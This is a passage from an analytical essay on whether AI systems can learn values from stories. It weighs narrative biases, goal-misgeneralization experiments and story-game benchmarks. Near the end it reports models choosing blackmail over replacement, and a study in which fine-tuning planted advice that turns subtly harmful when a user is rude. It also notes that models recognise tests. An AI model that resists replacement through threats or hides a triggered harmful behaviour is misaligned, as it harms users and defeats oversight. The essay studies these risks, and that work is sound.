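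The models that Marcuzzo and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. But as they point out, it would take considerable work to tell whether the improvement came from better reasoning or better memory. They suggest testing models on entirely new stories. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) uses newly generated allegories of historical events to study a related skill, interpreting hidden meanings.

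*Lessons Without Borders?* avoids part of the problem by using stories with no official moral for a model to remember. Summaries of 14 novels from different countries were translated into 14 languages, and three people wrote a moral for each story in each language. Morals by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer in meaning to the human ones than the human ones were to each other. In a separate survey, people preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people. However, the summaries came from Wikipedia, so the models may have known the novels. Summaries also leave out most of a narrator's comments and tone.

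The morals the models drew from stories also varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of its 14 languages. The models tended to express widely shared values, such as security and kindness, and to leave out less common ones, such as power and pleasure. They seem to produce roughly an average reading, which is useful when readers mostly agree but not when they are as divided as viewers were over Archie Bunker.

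Models can also judge the characters themselves. For *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort fictional characters into four levels, from moral paragons to villains. Characters with mixed records are probably harder to judge, judging by *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), which compared ten models' combined preferences with the choices of 25 participants. The models and participants read descriptions of what two people had done and chose which person was morally better. In five of the comparisons, one person had done something very good and something mildly bad, while the other had done two mildly good things. On these, the participants agreed with the models no more often than expected by chance. The study is small, but most protagonists have mixed records, including Rick, Baxter and nearly every antihero.

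*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models rank short descriptions of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people do. But on average, the models judge harm and unfairness more severely than people do, and disloyalty and disrespect for authority less severely. If a soldier in a novel deserts his friends, a model may therefore judge him less severely than most readers would.

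## Whether the exceptions average out over many stories

A machine could misjudge the soldier who deserts his friends, and many other characters, and still learn roughly the right values if such mistakes cancelled out over a large collection of stories. Premise 4 is that across many stories, the cases that fit outweigh the exceptions. Riedl uses this premise to answer the problem of the antihero. He told Science Friday that antiheroes are "a vast minority" of everything our society has produced, and that whatever a learning system sees repeatedly will dominate what it learns.

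Averaging over many stories doesn't require anyone to identify the antiheroes or unreliable narrators, as long as decent heroes and sincere narrators heavily outnumber them. If one novelist admires duelling and another is disgusted by it, their effects on the machine offset each other, and with enough novels neither matters much. Antiheroes like Tony Soprano and Walter White are also a fairly recent fashion, whereas a culture's stories include centuries of fairy tales and romances with more conventional heroes.

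### Who chooses the stories

Riedl didn't want anyone to remove the antiheroes by hand. In Vice's *If We Don’t Want AI to Be Evil, We Should Teach It to Read*, he said he was "very uncomfortable with curation", because a curator claims to know better than all of society what is right. He wanted to include everything from the Bible and fables to science fiction, since more examples would make it easier to find the "average behavior". The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, who liked the general idea of learning from fiction, told the same magazine that there was "no way not to filter it" and called the choice of stories a political question.

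Moreno seems to be right about this. Riedl had already made one large selection by choosing stories over other kinds of data, on the grounds that stories show a culture's values more correctly. Even a collection of "everything" contains only what publishers accepted and somebody later digitised. The designers also have to decide whether a police series with 200 episodes counts as one story or 200. That decision matters a great deal for American television, because 21 of the 34 prime-time dramas on the four main broadcast networks in autumn 2019 were about crime and the law, according to Color of Change's *Normalizing Injustice* (2020). A machine that counted episodes would learn much more about how detectives behave than about how people in most other jobs do.

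Riedl's worry about curators is still partly justified. A curator who excluded every story with a lawbreaking protagonist would exclude *Huckleberry Finn*. But averaging over many stories doesn't avoid the problem of whose values count, because the average depends on who got to publish.

Averaging also requires each story to count for or against a norm. Riedl and Harrison expected the stories that conform to a society's norms to outweigh those that challenge them. The literary scholar Sarah Dillon, in *The Function of Stories*, objects that many stories do both at once. Edmund Spenser wrote *The Faerie Queene* to teach gentlemen virtue, but the poem also questions the gender roles of its day. A program that counted it only as support for Elizabethan norms would miss that questioning. This is a problem for literature of that kind, but less of one for the pharmacy example, because few literary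 works are ambivalent about paying for medicine.

### Evidence that most protagonists are decent

The best evidence for premise 4 comes from an online survey in which 519 scholars and students of Victorian literature rated the motives, personality and criteria for choosing a spouse of characters from nineteenth-century British novels. They also rated their own emotional responses to each character and said whether the character was a protagonist, an antagonist, or an associate of one or the other. Across the novels as a whole, protagonists and their associates formed cooperative communities, while antagonists sought dominance in ways that threatened those communities.

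Riedl needs this pattern, and it appears in novels that were not written to instruct robots. The raters also knew the literature well, so they were presumably better than most readers at recognizing an unreliable narrator.

But the same people assigned the roles and rated the characters. Becky Sharp, for example, lies and schemes her way up through society in Thackeray's *Vanity Fair*. She is structurally a protagonist, but a reader who disapproves of her might call her an antagonist, and she would then support the pattern instead of counting against it. The labels for Goofus and Gallant had a similar weakness. This problem probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the protagonist is clear in most of these novels, as Elizabeth Bennet is in *Pride and Prejudice*.

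A more serious limitation is that the ratings describe whole characters, and a generally cooperative character can still do something indefensible in chapter 30.

The evidence from television is more mixed. Researchers analysed 485 Dutch prime-time programmes from spring 2012 and classed 28% of the main characters in fiction as good, 8% as bad and 47% as morally ambivalent, meaning that their aims and behaviour were partly good and partly bad. The researchers counted up to eight main characters in each programme, so not all of these were protagonists. The ambivalent characters typically committed social or professional offences, such as letting down a friend or breaking a rule at work, rather than crimes.

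Riedl may be right that full antiheroes are rare, but characters with mixed records are common. They may also be the bigger problem for an errand robot, which will have many more chances to tell a convenient lie than to commit a serious crime. In the Dutch programmes, bad characters who did wrong always suffered for it, but ambivalent ones got away with it more often, so a machine that learned from outcomes wouldn't reliably correct the mistake. Adding several centuries of older stories would dilute these characters, but it would also add everything people approved of then, including duels. Even rare stories can do harm, since in one experiment a small share of stories had a strong effect on a language model.

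The premise seems most likely to hold in stories for very young children. *Moral clarity decreases as viewer age increases* (2022) examined 30 popular American children's shows for cues about which behaviour was desirable. A cue was clear if, for instance, a hero did something moral or a villain was punished for doing something immoral. It was ambiguous if a villain did something moral or if someone benefited from doing something immoral. Shows popular with children aged two to five had clearer cues than shows popular with those aged six to seventeen.

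### Errors that stories share

Averaging removes errors that vary from one story to the next, but it does nothing about an error that the stories share. Suppose that the lesson a machine draws from story number i is

lesson = v + b + eᵢ

where v is what people really approve of, expressed as a score, b is an error common to all the stories, and eᵢ is an error peculiar to that one. The average over n stories is v + b plus the average of the individual errors. If those individual errors are independent, with a typical size of σ, their average has a typical size of σ/√n. A hundred stories therefore shrink it to a tenth of σ, and a million shrink it to a thousandth. But b stays exactly as large as it was.

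Riedl's reply covers individual errors, such as one novelist's fondness for duels. It works only if b is small, and there is an old argument in narrative theory that b is not small.

In *The Narrative Construction of Reality*, the psychologist Jerome Bruner (1991) starts from the idea of a script, a prescription for how to behave in a familiar situation such as eating in a restaurant. If someone describes a meal at which everybody followed the script, listeners will wonder why they are hearing about it. Bruner argues that a story worth telling has to be about a breach of the script, such as a diner refusing to pay or the waiter turning out to be the diner's long-lost son.

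Part of this supports Riedl. A breach presupposes a norm, so every story depends on expectations that its teller and audience share, which fits premise 1. But the norm is usually implicit, while the breach and people's responses to it take up most of the story. Bruner adds that a story needn't resolve the trouble or reach a morally right outcome. He also says that the breaches are often conventional themselves, and the same betrayed wives and fleeced innocents appear in story after story. One writer's crises therefore won't necessarily cancel out another's when a machine learns from many stories.

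Suppose 1,000 people each see someone shoplifting, and 950 tell the staff while 50 chase the thief. Telling the staff makes a dull story, so only 10 of those 950 cases become stories, compared with 40 of the 50 chases. Chases then make up 80% of the stories, though only 5% of the witnesses gave chase. With 50 stories, a machine's estimate of this share would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With 5,000 stories selected in the same way, the standard error would fall to about 0.6 points, and the machine would assign much more confidence to the false conclusion that people who see shoplifting usually chase the thief.

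Riedl could answer that he wanted to know what people admire, not how often they chase thieves, and that they may admire the chase. But people who enjoy a chase in a film may still prefer that a shop assistant or a robot leave the thief to the police.

Bruner's argument is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how large the shared error is. Hyvärinen (2016), in *Expectations and experientiality*, criticizes commentators for repeating Bruner's ideas more often than testing them, though this idea has had more critical discussion than most. A breach also doesn't force the protagonist to respond badly. A betrayed wife, for example, can hire a good solicitor. But a writer has reasons to prefer a more drastic response, because the hero has nothing to do if the police deal with the villain promptly. Someone has to count protagonists' responses across many stories to find out how they respond in practice.

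### How often the good characters are violent

Violence on television is one of the few kinds of drastic behaviour that researchers have counted on a large scale. In the *National Television Violence Study*, "good" characters started nearly 40% of violent incidents, but in at least part of the study "good" included characters who were both good and bad. Hwang (2001), in *Violence on American Television*, used the data from the study's third year, which covers more than 3,000 programmes, and found that characters who were simply good committed 4,731 violent acts, while those who were simply bad committed 7,200.

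| | Good characters | Bad characters |
|---|---|---|
| Violent acts per hour of television | 1.83 | 2.78 |
| Violence that the programme presented as justified | 64.1% | 5.2% |
| Violence meant to protect someone's life | 56.9% | 6.0% |
| Violence by characters central to the plot | 88.0% | 69.0% |

The table gives Riedl some support. Good characters were less violent than bad ones, and more than half of their violence was meant to save somebody. The programme-makers seem to have approved of it most of the time, so premise 3 was often true of them.

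But over a third of the good characters' violence was not presented as justified, even in programmes sympathetic to them. Hwang also found no meaningful difference between good and bad characters in how often programmes rewarded or punished their violence, so a machine couldn't have used those consequences to tell them apart. Hwang describes a 1987 study by Potter and Ware, which found that 97% of heroes' violent acts in network prime time appeared justified and 92% brought rewards. That study used a broader definition of violence, so the two sets of figures don't show a trend.

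Even the programme-makers' approval isn't enough. They can make violence look right by writing a plot in which somebody will die unless the hero acts at once. Such emergencies are rare in a pharmacy, and customers would judge a robot's violence by the circumstances there.

Heroes in some recent films are more violent in total than the villains. Muller, Moroco and colleagues (2020), in *Violence Depicted in Superhero-Based Films Stratified by Protagonist/Antagonist and Gender*, had five people watch ten of the highest-grossing superhero films of 2015 and 2016. Protagonists committed 22.7 violent acts an hour and antagonists 17.5. The films had more protagonists (66) than antagonists (44), which explains much of the gap, and the average antagonist was slightly more violent than the average protagonist. The study didn't record what the characters were trying to achieve, so violence used to rescue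 a city counts the same as violence used to attack it. People also watch superhero films partly for the fights, so the sample may not represent stories in general.

In that study's list of characters, Iron Man is a protagonist in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and an antagonist in *Captain America: Civil War*, where he leads the team opposing Captain America. A machine that judged characters by their role would copy him in the first film and avoid copying him in the second, even when he was doing much the same thing.

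Police dramas raise the same concern with characters closer to ordinary life. Color of Change, a racial justice organisation, argues that these series make heroes of police officers and prosecutors who violate people's rights. It describes a trailer for a *Law & Order* marathon in which officers break down doors while a voiceover says that enforcing the law sometimes takes a little disorder. One trailer doesn't show how often this happens, and the organisation is campaigning for the industry to reform. But if it is right about the genre, their writers share a habit that adding more police dramas to the collection would only reinforce.

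### Ninety-five per cent approved

A defender of premise 4 might accept all this but reply that violence is still a small part of what protagonists do. They also eat breakfast, answer the telephone and comfort their friends. *Themes in Superhero-Based Television Shows* describes Superman killing General Zod in *Man of Steel* by snapping his neck. But earlier in the film Superman rescues workers from a burning oil rig, and most of what he does would trouble nobody. If people approve of nearly everything protagonists do, a machine that copies them should act acceptably nearly all the time.

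This would follow if the machine chose its acts at random from all the stories, but no useful machine does that. It has to do what suits the situation, or it would comfort the cashier instead of paying. Suppose that a collection of stories contains 10,000 acts by protagonists, and that the people around the robot would approve of 9,500 of them. The numbers are invented:

| Situation | Acts | Approved | Share approved |
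|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 9,400 | 9,320 | 99% |
| Facing a wrongdoer | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| All situations | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

Now the robot sees a man slip a bottle of pills into his coat. Only the 600 acts in the second row are relevant, and people would disapprove of 420 of them. If the robot imitates protagonists in proportion to how often they do each act, it will behave unacceptably 70% of the time. If it always picks the most common act, it may do worse. Suppose 250 of the 600 acts involve force, 170 involve threats or tricks, and 180 involve calling for help. The robot will then use force every time.

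The 95% is accurate, but it doesn't establish Premise 4, which has to hold separately for each kind of situation the machine might face. Approved acts in one kind of situation can't make up for disapproved acts in another. Collecting ten times as many stories wouldn't help, because the second row would then contain 6,000 acts and people would still approve of only 30% of them.

A better reply is that "facing a wrongdoer" is too crude a category. Protagonists use force mostly when lives are at stake, and a machine that learned this distinction would not use force against the shoplifter. Hwang's figures partly support this, since most of the good characters' violence was meant to protect life. But dividing the situations more finely leaves fewer stories in each. If the 600 acts fell evenly into 100 kinds of confrontation, the machine would have only six examples of each, too few to average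 out one writer's oddities. It would need a much larger collection to restore the benefit of averaging. People rarely write stories in which someone quietly reports a petty thief to the manager, so even that collection would contain few of them.

Riedl and Harrison concede, in a paper that Vice quotes, that an agent trained on stories might show "psychotic-appearing behavior" in extreme circumstances. The example suggests that the circumstances needn't be very extreme for the robot, as long as they are the kind that storytellers find interesting.

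### Ordinary errands

Averaging should work well for the task Riedl and Harrison started with, which was asking people to describe a trip to the bank. The writers had no reason to invent a crisis, and their mistakes were mostly slips and omissions that differed from person to person, so a large number of stories removes them. An account of John walking to the bank and waiting for the teller is close to what Bruner calls a script, and it hardly counts as a story by his standard.

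Novels and films also contain ordinary errands, which their authors have little reason to distort. A character who buys aspirin on the way home probably pays for it, so premise 4 is likely to hold for much of everyday behaviour, even in stories that nobody commissioned. But authors tend to leave out the details of these errands because readers already know them. A novelist may write only that a character stopped at the chemist's. If the scene at the counter runs to three pages, something has probably gone wrong and the protagonist is about to do something that most customers wouldn't.

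## How a reward for acting like the protagonist could misgeneralise

Premise 5, that a machine rewarded for acting like protagonists will act in approved ways outside stories, could be false even if the other four premises are true. Suppose a robot has learned from thousands of accounts of ordinary errands in which the protagonist queues and pays for the medicine, and everybody approves. One night the robot finds the pharmacy closed and someone dying outside. It has learned to act as the protagonists did, but several rules fit that behaviour, and they require different actions here.

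### A wrong reward and a wrong rule

A machine that learns from stories can go wrong if its designers' method rewards acts that people condemn, because the machine will learn to do those acts. Robbery World would have failed this way as moral instruction, since John earned points for demanding the money. So would the thief that Peng and colleagues trained.

A machine can also go wrong when every act in training gets the score it deserves. It can learn a rule that differs from the intended one but happens to earn the same scores in training, and that rule can lead it to act differently later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls a wrong reward "goal misspecification" and a wrong rule "goal misgeneralization", and notes that a system can have both problems. For example, a robot might earn points for lying to a kidnapper's guard because the hero of a rescue story did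 so, which is already a doubtful reward. If the robot then starts lying to nurses, whom the story never mentioned, it has also generalised badly.

Designers can tell which has happened by working out how the bad act would have scored in training. If it would have scored well, they need to change the reward. If it would have scored badly but never came up, the reward may be fine, and the machine needed training on more kinds of situation.

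### The coin and the anti-expert

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the second problem. In one, an agent played CoinRun, an arcade-style game, and earned 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully past the enemies and obstacles to the end of the level. The agent had learned to go right, which had earned exactly the same reward in training as getting the coin.

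In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training favoured colour over shape. Similarly, if protagonists' acts and approved acts always coincide in a learner's training, it could learn either to act like a protagonist or to do what people approve of.

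Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for this kind of failure. The training has to be varied enough for the agent to acquire real skills, and there has to be a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Even then, the agent may learn the right goal, but the researchers expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler than the real goal or that provide more frequent feedback. If so, an agent is more likely to learn to act like the protagonist than to act in ways people approve of, because a simple story names its protagonist in nearly every sentence and may never mention what anyone thinks of him.

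*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest parallel to copying a protagonist. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. It was rewarded only for visiting the right spheres, although a side task also trained it to predict where the partner was. When the partner was replaced with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and did far worse than if it had moved at random. The agent could observe its own rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice that its new partner was wrong.

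Shah and colleagues didn't design this agent to fail, which makes the result more informative than most. They acknowledge that they built many of their other examples to show the problem, so those examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

Researchers have since found that language models also generalise in unintended ways. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes "emergent misalignment", in which extra training on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly across many subjects. The training sets that produce it include harmful advice, examples of reward hacking, and even unpopular aesthetic preferences. Harmful advice is itself bad training material, so that case isn't purely one of a model learning the wrong rule. But the model's behaviour also changes on subjects the material didn't cover.

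### Five rules that fit the same stories

The robot's training stories might all take place in pharmacies that are open. One night its neighbour, who has a prescription for an adrenaline pen to treat severe allergic reactions, has one and collapses outside the closed pharmacy. Pens are visible through the glass door. An ambulance could arrive in three minutes, and its crew carries adrenaline.

| Rule the robot may have learned | Pharmacy open | Pharmacy closed and the neighbour dying |
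|---|---|---|
| Do what is usual | Buys a pen | Goes home and comes back in the morning |
| Do what the main character does | Buys a pen | Smashes the door and injects her itself |
| Do what succeeds | Buys a pen | Takes the nearest pen, even from a passer-by who may need it |
| Do what the narrator excuses | Buys a pen | Smashes the door without calling anyone, because there was "no time" |
| Do what the people affected approve of | Buys a pen | Calls an ambulance and stays with her |

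When the pharmacy is open, most customers buy the pen, and so does John in the story. Buying it works, since he gets his medicine and nobody stops him. The narrator has nothing to excuse, and the pharmacist and the other customers approve. More stories of this kind would fit all five rules equally well.

A robot that has learned to do what is typical will leave the closed pharmacy even if someone is dying, because most people who find a shop closed aren't facing an emergency and simply return when it opens.

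The robot that copies main characters has no story about a pharmacy to copy, so it has to extrapolate from what main characters do in other stories. If it has read adventure stories, it may well infer that the lead would break the glass and save her single-handed. The robot that does what succeeds considers only whether it gets a pen. Snatching one from a passer-by is quicker than breaking a door, and the robot gives no weight to that person's allergy.

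A robot that has learned to do what narrators excuse looks for acts that come with a good excuse. Saving a dying woman would excuse almost anything, so this robot has little reason to check whether there was time to phone. It differs from the main-character robot mainly in that it would leave the door alone if there were no emergency, because it would have no excuse, whereas the main-character robot might break in out of curiosity.

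The last robot calls the ambulance because the neighbour, the pharmacist and the people in the street would want that when help is three minutes away. If the ambulance were 40 minutes away, many of them would probably approve of breaking the glass, so this robot would break it. The main-character robot would also do the right thing in that case, so anyone who watched it that night would think it had learned the right rule.

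Some experiments suggest that adding more varied stories could help. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, their agents became much better at going for the coin. Shah and colleagues report a similar result from a small simulated world in which an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. Shields protected the agent but earned no points. An agent trained only on short runs, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters. Agents trained on longer runs, which included periods without monsters, went back to collecting apples.

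But the added stories have to distinguish "do what the main character does" from "do what people approve of". A story in which the protagonist finds the pharmacy closed and calls an ambulance fits both rules. The robot needs a story in which the protagonist does something wrong and the robot earns nothing for copying it. A reward for acting like the protagonist would still give the robot points for copying the wrong act. Somebody therefore has to judge the act without relying on the character's role, and a machine with access to such judgements has much less need of the role.

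*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its largest regret rather than maximise its average reward. An agent's regret in a situation is the gap between the best reward available there and the reward it got. Suppose the coin is at the end of 99 levels out of 100. An agent that always runs right earns an average of 9.9 points out of a possible 10, so training for a high average has little left to correct. But its regret in the remaining level is 10, so training to reduce the largest regret would concentrate on that level. The paper proves that an agent which comes close to the best average can still have the wrong goal, while one that minimises its worst regret can't. In small simulated worlds, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. For the robot, such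 a method would focus on closed pharmacies however rare they were, but it would still need a correct score for each act there.

Shah and colleagues also suggest that a system could keep every rule that fits its training and ask a person when the rules disagree. This would suit the pharmacy robot quite well. All five rules agree while the pharmacy is open, so the robot buys the pen, and it phones somebody when they conflict. But a system that acts only when all its rules agree may ask about nearly everything, and the neighbour can't wait long for an answer.

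### What is peculiar to protagonists

Any learner can mistake a proxy for a goal, but some peculiarities of protagonists make them especially misleading proxies. This argument rests on how writers build plots, not on experiments, although Peng and colleagues do report that their method can teach an agent "trope knowledge", meaning the conventions of a particular kind of storytelling. They consider this a strength, which it is for a character in a game.

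Protagonists' risks tend to pay off because the author arranges it. Suppose that driving a patient to hospital through red lights is worth 10 if it works and −50 if it ends in a crash. If it works 90% of the time in stories, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and a machine that estimates the odds from stories will drive. If it really works 60% of the time, the value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14. Tragedies contain plenty of risks that end badly, but a thriller's hero usually has to survive the first car chase for the plot to continue, and averaging over many stories doesn't remove an error that their authors share.

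Endings also vindicate protagonists' rule-breaking. A police chief takes a detective off a case, the detective carries on, and the original suspect turns out to be the killer. A machine that has read many such plots may conclude that an order to stop usually comes from someone who has misunderstood the situation. If a pharmacist refused to hand over tablets because they would react badly with another drug the patient takes, a robot with this lesson would treat the refusal as an obstacle and look for a way round it. Real pharmacists usually have a good reason to refuse, but stories seldom show such refusals being obeyed.

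A protagonist's opponents often really are villains. When the hero distrusts a stranger on thin evidence, the suspicion turns out to be right because the author has made the stranger guilty. An agent that copied the hero's suspicions would act on the same thin evidence among people who are mostly innocent. For example, it might follow a man out of a pharmacy because he kept his hand in his coat.

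The last distortion is that the plot depends on the protagonist. If someone more competent could deal with the problem, the author has to get that person out of the way, which is why telephones in thrillers often don't work. A machine could learn from this that everything depends on it. Outside the pharmacy, it would treat the neighbour itself even when paramedics could do it better. The belief would also be false for almost every copy of the machine. If a company sold 10,000 of these robots, each would be ready to take charge of any emergency it came across, even if several other robots were already there.

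An errand robot collecting a prescription is a helper, because the prescription belongs to the patient and the pharmacist decides whether to dispense it. A robot that copies the protagonist has therefore copied the wrong character. This is a problem even if premise 3 holds without exception. Audiences may sincerely approve when a detective searches a suspect's flat, but they are approving of a search by a detective, and the same people would object to a search by the robot that delivers their medicine.

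One could instead reward the robot for acting like a helper. Good helpers in fiction report what they find, do their own part, and leave the main decisions to others. But a gangster's driver is also a helper, and in *The Apartment* Baxter helps his bosses deceive their wives. Copying helpers would stop the robot from overrating its own importance, but it wouldn't teach the robot whom to help.

### Games in which the player is the protagonist

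MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how much a protagonist's success conflicts with good conduct. It consists of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes in total. The player chooses the main character's actions from a list and earns points and achievements that the game's writers set. Labels on the choices record whether they involve misconduct, such as deception, stealing or killing, whether they reduce other characters' well-being, and how much power they give the player.

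*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares several agents on ten of these games, including *Undercover Agent* and *Trials of the Thief-Taker*. The researchers chose the ten for their wide range of ethical problems. In the table, an agent that picks actions at random scores 100 for both violations and power-seeking.

| Agent | Share of available points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
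|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained to earn points | 29.7% | 162 | 164 |
| The same, with an "artificial conscience" during training | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Trained to earn points, then steered away from misconduct | 15.6% | 100 | 96 |
| Llama 2 (a small language model) | 12.8% | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2 with an instruction to behave ethically | 12.4% | 97 | 99 |

The agent trained to earn points committed 62% more violations than one that chose at random, so a machine that learned "do what succeeds" from these protagonists would learn a good deal of misconduct. But the reward itself favoured these acts, so this is a wrong reward rather than a case of misgeneralisation. The violation scores are also totals, and an agent that survives longer has more time to commit violations. The labels mark breaches of fixed principles, which differ from disapproval. For example,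 an undercover agent who lies to a murderer breaks a principle against deception, but few readers would object.

The trade-off between success and good conduct looks much less severe in the third row. The artificial conscience is a language model that predicts how harmful each choice is, and the agent's score for a choice drops if the prediction passes a threshold. This removed about nine-tenths of the extra violations, and the agent lost only about 7% of its points. Most of the misconduct therefore wasn't needed to do well. Mujtaba and colleagues' own method, in the fourth row, steers a finished agent without retraining it, which is convenient, but the agent lost about half its points. Llama 2's result is very little evidence about restraint, because it hardly played better than chance.

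Later results with language models are mixed. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trained three small models to give survey answers that placed less value on achievement or on power, then had them play the hero in a benchmark of story games that asks players to maximise points. After training to place less value on achievement in their answers, all three models earned lower game scores, as one would expect. After training to place less value on power in their answers, the benchmark's overall measure of power stayed the same for Qwen3 8B, rose by 5.45 for Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 1.69 for Falcon3 7B. So training a model to answer differently about power didn't reliably change how it used power as the hero of a story.

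Stronger models have played the 25 text adventures that Ammanabrolu and colleagues used for GALAD. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *TextQuests*, let each model play with and without the official hint booklets, which in effect describe how a successful protagonist behaves. These are some of the results, with progress as a percentage of each game's milestones and harm as a total for the acts labelled harmful:

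| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Harm without hints | Harm with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 70.0 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2 | 61.4 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| o3 | 30.9 | 60.4 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2 | 60.6 | 15.9 | 25.6 |

Harm rose with progress for four of these five models, but proportionally less. GPT-5 did about 0.46 units of harm for each percentage point of progress without hints and 0.31 with them. OpenAI's o3 nearly doubled its progress and did slightly less harm. Advancing in the games seems to require some bad behaviour, but models differ in how much they add. The labels are crude here too, since a break-in is labelled harmful whatever the reason for it. Crowd workers who saw a sample of the labelled scenes in context found a moral issue in only 81% of them.

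### Can a capable model tell a story from its own situation?

A defender of learning from stories could say that current models are more capable than all this suggests. Unlike a small agent in a maze, which has no concept of a story, a large language model can explain why telephones fail in thrillers and why nobody should drive like a film hero. It might therefore learn from protagonists without expecting their luck or copying their lawbreaking.

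There is some evidence that models can recognise artificial situations. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.5 found a tendency toward "evaluation awareness", meaning that the model sometimes showed signs of recognising a test. The same newsletter presents a Risk Index that averages six tests, including MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from *TextQuests*. Claude Opus 4.5 had the safest average at the time, but evaluation awareness may make that result harder to interpret. If a model can tell that it is in a game, it may behave better or worse there than it would elsewhere. For example, a model that steals in *Zork I* may do so only because it is playing a game.

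Knowing the difference also doesn't ensure that a model acts on it. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that arranged a woman's social life before the pandemic, always in restaurants, and learned to book restaurants instead of following her preferences. During the pandemic it knows that she would rather meet by video call, but it still tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant, using what it knows about her. In the anti-expert experiment, a real agent ignored evidence it could observe. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that a better understanding of the world can make this problem worse, because a system with the wrong goal will then plan more competently towards it.

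A more basic difficulty for the defence is that premise 5 depends on lessons carrying over from stories to life. A model that kept the two entirely separate would copy neither the hero's recklessness nor his honesty at the counter. The defender needs a model that carries over only what people would approve of. Such a model would already have a good grasp of approval, so the protagonist's role would add little.

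Fortune (2025) describes an experiment from that year in which models' only real options were to accept being replaced or to blackmail an engineer by threatening to reveal an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The scenario resembles a thriller plot, so the models may have been playing a part, but they may also have treated the situation as real. The rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

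If the models were playing a part, that is only partly reassuring, because real emergencies can also look like fiction. A woman dying outside a locked pharmacy, with the medicine visible through the glass, could be the opening scene of a story. A direct test of whether models are playing a part would give a model the same events once as a story and once as a task with real tools, and compare its choices. It would also have to avoid telling the model to win. MACHIAVELLI's prompts set target achievements, whereas *ABHBench* (2026) has models play a story game without any moral rules and samples each decision repeatedly to estimate how likely the model is to make each choice. That comes closer to measuring what a model does by default as the main character, though still inside a game.

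## What language models absorb from characters in stories

Language models were trained on many novels, and therefore on many protagonists, long before anyone tested them on story games. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, report that the first GPT's training data included about 7,000 commercial novels, and that fiction made up about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA. They compared versions of Google's BERT trained with and without novels, and concluded that fiction mainly teaches a model to produce plausible people who don't exist.

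In this kind of training, a language model learns to predict a story's words. It gets no reward for acting like any of the characters, whereas Quixote earned points for doing what a story described. The usual measure of the model's error on a word is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave that word. Suppose a customer in a story shouts "Idiot!" at a pharmacist, and the model gave that word a probability of 0.01. The error is 4.6. If the model gave the first word of the pharmacist's answer a probability of 0.5, the error on that word is 0.7. Training reduces both errors, and the customer's outburst produces the bigger correction because it was harder to predict. The model gets better at writing both characters, regardless of which one is the protagonist or whether anyone approves of their behavior.

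Developers train a chat model further so that it answers users as the Assistant, a helpful character with a fairly stable manner, rather than as the customer. *Story Imprinting*, a paper from September 2026, directly tests which characters in the stories change the Assistant. Story imprinting is the researchers' name for the effect in which the Assistant adopts traits that characters show.

### Helpers who turn harmful after an insult

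The researchers had language models write thousands of short scenes in which one person asks another for help with an ordinary task, such as planning a trip. In most of them, both people are polite and the advice is good. In the rest, the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The narration is neutral and doesn't comment on either person's actions or describe their thoughts.

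The researchers gave GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 of these stories. Another model then played a user asking for advice, often on subjects the stories hadn't covered, such as medicine and finance. In half the conversations, the user was rude once. The table shows the share of those conversations in which the Assistant gave harmful advice, for both GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6.

| Extra training | GPT-4.1 | Kimi-K2.6 |
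|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 6,000 stories, none with harmful advice | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| 6,000 stories, 100 with harmful advice | 16% | 18.6% |

The GPT-4.1 model trained on 100 harmful stories never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite. It had learned the condition along with the behaviour, so tests using only polite messages would have missed the problem. With 2,000 harmful stories, Kimi's rate of harmful advice to rude users reached 59.9%.

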